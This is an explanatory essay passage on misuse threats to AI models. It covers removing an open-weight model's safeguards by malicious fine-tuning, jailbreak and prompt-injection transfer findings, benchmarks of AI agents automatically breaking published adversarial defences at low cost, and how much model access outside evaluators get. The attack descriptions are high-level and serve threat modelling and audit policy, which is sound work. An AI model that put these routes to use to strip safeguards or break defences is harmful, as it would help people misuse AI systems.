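Someone who holds the weights may also be able to remove the model's safeguards by malicious fine-tuning, and then they don't need a jailbreak. Suppose the best white-box jailbreak works on 5% of harmful requests to an open-weight model. That figure says almost nothing about a user who retrains the model until it answers. This user can do everything that a white-box attacker who only changes the input can do, and more, so at the same budget:

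R(retraining) ≥ R(white) ≥ R(black)

The first part applies only when the attacker runs the model. Someone attacking a company's email agent can't retrain the company's copy of the model, even if the model is open-weight. For that attacker, a white-box test of inputs is still the right worst case for the model. A developer who reports only jailbreak rates for a downloadable model has left out the strongest misuse threat.

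### A gap of about four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a task that only closed models can do in January will be possible with downloadable weights around May. A company's filters and account bans would then delay someone who wants help with a harmful task, but wouldn't stop them if they could wait and retrain an open model.

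The gap doesn't mean that attackers will have the weights of any particular closed model after four months, or that inputs prepared on an open model will work on a closed one with comparable abilities. Two models with equal test scores can have very different training data and safeguards. Transfer depends more on how similar the models are than on whether their abilities match. In the AgentDojo experiments, injections prepared on a small Qwen model worked far better on larger Qwen models than on GPT-5.

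Fewer people can run the best open models than can download them, because the largest ones need expensive hardware. A single figure for how far open models lag also leaves out differences between tasks, and they may be further behind on the abilities that matter most for a particular harm.

### Skill as well as access

An attacker with full access to a model still needs the skill to exploit it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could supply that skill. Each agent received the code of a published defence for image classifiers, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could alter them. The agent broke the defence if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. Of the 75 defences, 51 came from real research code, and 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course.

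In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent on the research code. It got 31 of the 51 defences running properly, obtained a usable gradient for 22, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library. To help the agents, the researchers had divided the work into four steps. General-purpose coding agents without this structure broke none of the defences.

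Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the version published that July. The table combines the two versions.

| Attacker | Research code | Simplified exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

These scores are more than a year old and may understate what agents can do now. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet as of March 2026. A related experiment, *Claudini* (2026), suggests that agents have improved. Its agents had full access to open-weight language models and devised attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, although they did much worse without a library of those methods to build on.

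Agents could also make attacks cheaper. In the March 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defence and succeeded 13% of the time, which is roughly $4 in model fees for each defence broken. If agents become this cheap against commercial systems, a defence that relies on an attack costing $2,000 to develop, like the one facing the invented fraudster, will deter far fewer people. Weights are also worth more to an attacker who can get the expertise to use them for a few dollars.

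### How much auditors can see

Outside evaluators who test a company's model before release often have less access than someone who downloads an open-weight model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit, because auditors with access to its internals can run stronger attacks, study how the model works and retrain it to see what it can do.

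Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that more access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and that more time and information also help them avoid overstating one. Evaluators often get days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Real attackers can keep trying for months after release, so giving evaluators more access than most attackers have is one way to make up for the lack of time.

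Stronger attacks are a less convincing reason to give evaluators deeper access to language models than to image classifiers, because gradients help less with language models. Retraining is a better reason, since it shows what the model would do for someone who stole the weights. Evaluators can learn some of this without the weights if the company lets them query a version that doesn't refuse. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access, although the public never sees such a version.

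*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when anything stronger is necessary. Auditors can easily repeat queries, the answers show how the system behaves in practice, and weaker access carries fewer risks. These reasons are persuasive for an audit of how a product treats its customers, but less so for a model whose weights may leak, because its behaviour behind the company's filters would no longer be relevant after a leak.

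Charnock and colleagues list several reasons companies may withhold access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and someone who works for several companies could carry knowledge between them. Even the probabilities of a model's outputs can reveal its size and parts of its design. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without refusals, and deeper access creates more opportunities to steal the weights. Companies also need staff to supervise the work, and a long evaluation may delay a release.

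Most of these concerns are reasonable, since every additional evaluator who holds the weights could leak them. But companies can allow deeper tests without handing over the weights. They can let evaluators run some white-box tools through a controlled interface, use temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and record what each evaluator does. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably reduce the risks enough, though some of the technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models.

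Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. Companies that gave more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively, each giving evaluators more information about the model than the last. The code doesn't specify these levels, so a company could reasonably claim to meet it while letting evaluators do little more than send prompts.
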